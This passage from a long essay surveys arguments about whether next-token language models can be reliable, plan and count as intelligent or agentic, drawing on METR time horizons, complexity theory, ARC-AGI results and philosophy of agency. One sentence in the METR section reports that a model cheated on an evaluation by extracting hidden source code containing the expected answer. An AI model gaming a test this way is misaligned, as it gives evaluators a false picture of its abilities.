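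*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) keeps the pessimistic assumption that later tokens can't undo an earlier error, because it requires that two texts never become more alike as they grow. But it allows more than one right answer by accepting any output close enough to a reference. LeCun's formula can also allow this, because he defines e by a whole set of correct answers. In that case, e is smaller than the chance of departing from one particular text, and it may be much smaller for an essay or a program. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) sensibly points out that the algebra is correct, but that it is still an open question whether real systems behave as it predicts, especially those with a program that checks their output.

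The same algebra can also support optimism. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e),

or 69 tokens when e is 0.01, 693 when it is 0.001, and 6,931 when it is 0.0001. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the length about ten times greater. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, so such tests can make progress seem to stall while the feasible length of tasks keeps growing exponentially.

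Sinha and colleagues then measured how errors build up in a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

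Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so e was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and using larger models didn't solve the problem. One would expect this from a text predictor, since a record full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. This result supports LeCun's worry better than his formula does, because it connects accumulating errors to how developers train models.

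But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have shifted their objective from continuing the text toward answering correctly. They may also have been ignoring the record, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

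Another experiment measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps failed independently, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. All three models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much more clearly defined than most work.

### Measured time horizons

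METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length in human time instead of tokens. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR has people and models attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating each model's success to the human time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, which is usually several times less.

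*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability (a lower e in the formulas above) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (a higher c).

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) showed that something like LeCun's formula fitted METR's data reasonably well. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

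In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a more general curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, usually about 0.6, while the human testers had about 0.37. These values imply the following success rates.

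| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On long tasks, the models do much better than they would with a constant error rate, but not as well as humans with the same horizon. They also do worse on short tasks, which matters for anyone who needs near-perfect reliability. The data aren't enough to determine how long a task models can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

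The risk of failure can fall during a task even if the model doesn't get more careful, because tasks of the same length differ, and a model that has come a long way through one has probably been given one that suits it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would come out all successes or all failures, rather than about two thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come from something specific that it couldn't do, rather than from random slips.

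METR's later figures are harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported that a new set of tasks in January 2026 raised its horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

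In METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

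Success rates on ordinary work are lower than on METR's benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's benchmark, and the forecasts built on it, greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He is right that a time horizon measured on clean, automatically scored tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones, and METR gives the same caveat in its documentation.

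OpenAI's figures don't support the accumulation argument, though. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would have dropped to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. This is only a rough check, because the two groups may contain different kinds of tasks. Success also varied more with the kind of work than with its length, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models.

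### A fixed amount of computation per token

LeCun also objects in his slides that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The K2 flagship, for example, sends each token through 61 layers whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. A longer text gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in the single pass that produces each token. If the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The total number of gates may grow polynomially with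 the length of the input, but the number of gates on any path from input to output must stay below a fixed limit.

TC⁰ includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list. But suppose someone has five cups in a row, reads out a long list of swaps and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to carry out the swaps one at a time, each on the result of the last. If TC⁰ is as limited as most complexity theorists believe, which nobody has proved, then neither a circuit of fixed depth nor a single pass of a transformer can solve this problem for lists of every length.

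A chain of thought removes the obstacle. The model writes down the order of the cups after the first swap, reads it back, carries out the second swap, and so on. Every token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many intermediate tokens the model can write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the benefit is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve the cup problem and any other that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by such a power, which covers most practical algorithms.

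LeCun's complaint is therefore true of a single token, but generating one token at a time lifts the restriction for a model that can write out its working. However, the theorem shows only that some setting of the parameters could do this, not that training will find that setting. Real models can also read back only a limited amount of text.

The theorem also doesn't explain most failures we see. None of the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested could reliably add up more than about six numbers from the dictionary in one turn without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, its version with a chain of thought, could add over 100. Yet adding up a list is inside TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle do it in parallel.

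### Training on the correct preceding tokens

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found a problem in training rather than generation. Their test uses a star graph, a central node with several arms of equal length. The model receives all the graph's connections in random order, plus the centre and the tip of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that tip.

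Suppose the centre is 7 and the two arms are 7–3–9–4 and 7–5–1–8. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Choosing the 5 is the only difficult step, because 3 is also connected to 7 and the model has to trace the path back from 8 to know which arm to take. After the 5, each step has only one possible next number.

Ordinary next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct preceding tokens at every position, even if it would have written different ones. When the model has to predict the 1, it has already been given the 5, so it can get the 1 right by looking up what else 5 is connected to, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.

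Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to plan. Only the first step still requires tracing the whole path, and the networks failed to learn how to do that from that one token. They chose an arm at random, so with two arms they were right half the time, even on graphs like those in training.

LeCun's argument assumes that a model has learned to predict well but makes occasional errors while writing. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, the model never learns to predict the first step, though it gets the later steps right. Generating one token at a time doesn't cause this failure. Ordinary next-token training worked when the networks wrote the path backwards from the goal, because each node then has only one possible predecessor.

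They also tried replacing the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder, so that a network had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. Networks trained this way could learn the first step, which confirmed that the cheat had interfered with learning it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) rearranges the training text so that some information about what comes later appears earlier, without changing the network or the objective.

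Reinforcement learning is another possible remedy, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of being given the correct preceding tokens. In their proof about strings of bits, Tsilivis et al. show that this works in one simplified case.

The outcome also depends on where the graph is stored. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had transformers memorise one large star graph in their parameters instead of reading a new one each time. Ordinary next-token training then did teach them to choose the right first step.

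The star graph therefore shows that next-token training can fail to teach planning on a task simple enough to code in a few lines, but not that it always fails. The task is unusual because it has one hard decision, followed by steps that give no further information about it, and no text that explains the decision. Human writing often includes such explanations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku does choose some rhymes in advance, as the previous section described.

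### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued that even models with a chain of thought break down when problems get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them.

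Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size, with and without a long chain of thought. The extra thinking made little difference or hurt on the smallest puzzles, but helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero either way. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened by about ten discs. Near this point the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

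Occasional errors can produce a sudden collapse, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 would solve 53% of puzzles with 6 discs, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and almost none with 10. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of execution, because the models seem to have the correct plan and follow it for many moves before they fail. This fits the Tower of Hanoi well, but it doesn't explain why the models' reasoning got shorter on harder puzzles.

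Alex Lawsen published the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. It argued that the models had hit limits on output length, and that they did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later explained that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained errors. Its best point, which still holds, is that Apple's researchers scored the models as failing some puzzles that had no solution. These were some of the larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river.

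Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also thought that Apple's test mainly penalised models for having no tools. They reported that a model that had labelled a puzzle impossible solved it once it was given tools. But many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, and writing one shows only that a model has learned the procedure. Apple had measured whether a model could carry out a thousand steps without a mistake.

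In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments with these objections in mind. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long. The models still struggled at around 8 discs, so limits on output length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

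Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), where a small language model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software gave the model the strategy and the current position and asked for only one move at a time. It repeated each question until one move had a clear lead in votes, and discarded answers that looked malformed. The model did none of the planning, so the experiment can't show whether such models reason well, but the moves still came from a system that writes one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on the answer to a whole series of steps brought only marginal gains. Voting on every move works much better because it catches a mistake before the next move builds on it.

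## Whether scaling has produced intelligence

A model that writes one token at a time can carry out long computations if it has room to write out its intermediate steps. The case against intelligence in such models therefore has to rest on what scaling has achieved in practice. To judge that, we need a definition of intelligence, which the two sides rarely share, and we need to know which improvements came from scaling.

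### What counts as intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a score for an agent π:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ that give out a limited amount of reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. A chess engine scores poorly because it can succeed in only one kind of environment. The score doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities.

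François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles discussed below, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If one person masters a new game in ten rounds and another needs ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up playing equally well.

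AI companies often prefer a third standard, performance at human work. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A program that had practised every office job for a million years might meet OpenAI's standard but do poorly by Chollet's. A small network that quickly learns new grid puzzles but can do nothing else would partly meet Chollet's standard and fail the other two.

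### What a scaling law predicts

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (D had a different meaning in the previous formula for average loss). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it estimates the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28, with losses calculated using natural logarithms.

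For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both quantities by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves the part that training can remove. Adding parameters without more data could never bring the loss below 1.85, which is why people worry about running out of text.

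Developers can forecast loss well. In *Will scaling work?*, an essay written as a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic, the podcaster Patel (2023) cites OpenAI's statement that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The sceptic makes the good point that language models already beat people at predicting the next token, but people want them for other tasks. The formula for loss gives an average over all text, and passages that prove a theorem or repair a program contribute very little to that average, so the formula can't be used to predict when a model will be able to do either.

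In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from how the answers were scored. If an answer has five tokens and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 3%, while one that does so 70% of the time scores 17%, and 90% of the time, 59%. With partial credit, the same models would show steady improvement.

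Schaeffer's explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but predicting them would still require knowing the loss at which a model gets good enough at each step of a given task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as the main measure of progress in AI. Yet according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. He expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

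### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to measure the ability to learn new skills rather than stored knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, which the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people without special training tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

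By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of the puzzles at $2.20 each. A system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at $30 each. The best entry in the annual competition, which limits entrants to a small computing budget, solved 24%. A year later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% in the competition and that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25%. A press release from her team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures and says that the system used open-source AI without internet access.

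ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It puts a system into small turn-based games without explaining the controls, the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

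ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

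| Model | Result reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

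TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different columns. On the Standard harness alone, the best score still rose from under 1% to 81% in the benchmark's first nine months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on each game's objects and rules and on its own unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented as it played. The games were new and nobody had told Astra the rules, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such a system only reproduces familiar text.

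It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's full sense. Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs within a game, but not the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize therefore does not claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI.

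Professional work is a different test from unfamiliar games, and an employer might well value consistency more than speed at such games. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. But on a test of finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports, it answered only 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

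### How much of this came from scale

"Scaling alone" originally meant using more parameters and more text with the same training objective. OpenAI's figures for its base models allow a rough check of how much that contributed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

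Three years at the slower rate add up to a drop in loss of 0.066, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet in those years models went from completing tasks that take people minutes to completing tasks that take hours. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That is probably close to the truth, but the figures don't quite prove it. The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, and nobody outside the company knows its entropy, which is the lowest average loss a model could reach. If the losses were already close to that floor, a small drop could be a large part of the improvement still possible. Developers also learned to reach a given loss with smaller models, which reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning and long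 chains of thought.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) argues from the same data, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, that pretraining can still improve. He is right about 2026, but OpenAI credits the faster fall to long-term research as well as to investment in computing power, so even this improvement did not come from size alone.

The effect of post-training is harder to isolate. Reinforcement learning taught models to use long chains of thought well, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or brings out those the base model already had. The effect of computation at answer time is easier to see, because the parameters stay the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at "max". But more reasoning didn't always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, higher than at "low".

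The scaffold made an even larger difference. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record instead raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but the vendor is describing its own product and ARC Prize has not verified the result.

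One can see the better harness as compensating for a weakness in the model or as removing an unfair obstacle. A person who forgot all his reasoning after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that he couldn't learn. On the second view, the Provider Adapter measures the model's ability more fairly, though the Standard harness is still better for comparing models. On either view, the 37-point change can't be an effect of the model's size, because the parameters didn't change.

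Small systems have also done surprisingly well. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, and that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier prize-winning entry from the group, in which a small open-source language model wrote and ran Python code to solve each game. These scores come from different sets of games and puzzles, so we can't rank the entries against Astra. But they show that this kind of test doesn't require a very large model, although the small language models had been pretrained on a great deal of text.

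None of this makes scale unimportant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are about 80 points apart on the Standard harness, so most of that difference must come from the models themselves. But developers changed the pretraining, post-training and amount of reasoning between models, and they have not published experiments that would separate the effects. The available evidence supports the claim that scaling combined with other improvements produced systems that learn new games efficiently, but not that scaling alone did. In 2023, Patel likewise forecast a 70% chance that scaling, combined with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

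### Brown against LeCun

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, debated the question. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a very simple rule, applied on a huge scale, produced complex minds. As evidence, he said that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers had found circuits for mathematics inside models that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

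LeCun granted that language models are useful and contain more knowledge than any person has. He objected that next-token prediction works for language only because a vocabulary is finite, which lets a model give every possible next token a probability, while no model can do this for every possible next frame of a video. A camera panning across a room may reveal any of countless arrangements of furniture, and a system trained to predict each pixel uses capacity on details that nobody could foresee. LeCun said that researchers had tried this for twenty years without success.

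His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns the current scene into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the list for a later or hidden scene. Because training compares lists instead of pixels, the system can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, and keep what matters, such as where a thrown ball will land. The designers have to prevent the system from giving every scene the same list, because its predictions would then always be right but contain no information about the scene. To plan, the system would use its internal model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the action with the best predicted result.

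LeCun and Brown therefore disagree about what a network should predict and whether text contains enough about the world, but LeCun doesn't object to learning by prediction or to large networks. His strongest point is the practical one he made in the debate, that no robot could clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, though people find this easy. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". By then he chaired AMI Labs, a company that develops his approach. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't test his claim about the physical world, because OpenAI's models received the games as text and every game has a small number of exact states.

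Astra's results do count against another part of LeCun's argument. In the interview with Lex Fridman that HackerNoon reposted, he also listed persistent memory, reasoning and planning among the abilities that language models lack. Astra explored unfamiliar games, inferred their goals and made multi-step plans to reach them. The harness supplied the memory, but the model did the reasoning and planning.

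### Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for over a decade that networks trained on statistics imitate patterns without a reliable grasp of logic or causes. According to The Decoder, he wants to combine them with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. A symbolic program for addition works on numbers of any length, while a network may learn to add only numbers like those in its training data.

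The best argument for Marcus is the way two successful ARC systems work, with a neural network proposing ideas and an ordinary program carrying them out exactly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a later version of Poetiq's solver, which has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

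Marcus can fairly call these hybrids, but the networks wrote the symbolic parts themselves. Astra also reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where it kept its symbols in its reasoning and notes. So the results support his view that explicit symbols help, but count against the stronger view that developers must build in symbolic machinery before a network can reason well.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

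In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. The four, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, assumed that humans have general intelligence, in varying degrees, and asked whether current models would qualify by the same standard. They pointed out that judges in a Turing test had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, and that models had won Olympiad gold and helped to prove theorems. They accused sceptics of responding to each success by predicting that models would fail at something slightly harder.

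The accusation is fair to critics who never say what would change their minds, but less fair to Chollet, who published a definition and a test in advance. Chen's list also mostly covers what models can do and includes little about how efficiently they learn. Months after the comment appeared, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, even if a poor harness was partly the cause. By Chollet's standard, the evidence for the comment's conclusion is better now than when it was published.

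*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". A system could have the broad competence that Chen and colleagues describe and still fall far short of OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work. Others object that the comparison treats people and models as black boxes, although we know that developers built the models to predict tokens. But knowing how the models were trained is no reason to ignore what they can do.

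### Forecasts that events overtook

Patel's sceptic cited an estimate that a model would need about 10^35 FLOP of training to write a convincing scientific paper, and therefore 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. No known training run has come close to that much compute. Yet Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, one after another. The estimate failed because it extrapolated from pretraining loss and left out everything developers could add after pretraining.

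Before launching its benchmark, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than people. It now reports instead that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a human.

Believers in scaling were only partly right about how models would improve. Patel's believer reasoned that a hundredfold increase in scale had turned GPT-3 into GPT-4, and that companies could afford another ten-thousandfold increase. But for almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell, and the large gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The believer's other prediction, that new training methods would add as much as a very large increase in size, has held up better.

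## What agency is, and which of its conditions language models are said to lack

According to the argument from prediction, language models lack both intelligence and agency, but these are separate claims. A system that answered every question correctly but never tried to bring anything about would be intelligent by some of the standards above, but few people would call it an agent. The word "agent" has several established uses. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, as *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) points out. The software industry often uses the term for programs that call a language model several times. Philosophers want to know how acting, as when someone reaches for a bicycle, differs from merely having effects, as when the wind blows someone into it.

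### Four notions of agency

Daniel Dennett's notion is the easiest to satisfy, because it depends only on how we can best predict a system. Someone playing against a chess program can't work through its code during the game, but can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen and believes a bishop is threatening it. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the program really is. Dennett sometimes went further, writing that a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). He excluded thermometers by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as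 a physical object or an artefact.

Donald Davidson held that an action is an event that has a reason among its causes, and that a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the man's fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally.

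Whether a machine can meet Davidson's condition depends on what beliefs and desires are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a popular theory by Robert Stalnaker that defines the two together. On this theory, a system desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. Some rival theories also require conscious experience, such as pleasure at the thought of getting what one wants. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a minimal notion of agency for AI, which requires that a system act on its beliefs and desires and that its actions make sense given its world model.

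In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory. If a bird has learned to peck when its visual system indicates a red pellet, and pecks because of this, the theory counts its peck as an action. Butlin objects that the theory would also count as an agent AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, but it has only a function, as a heart does, and doesn't pursue a goal.

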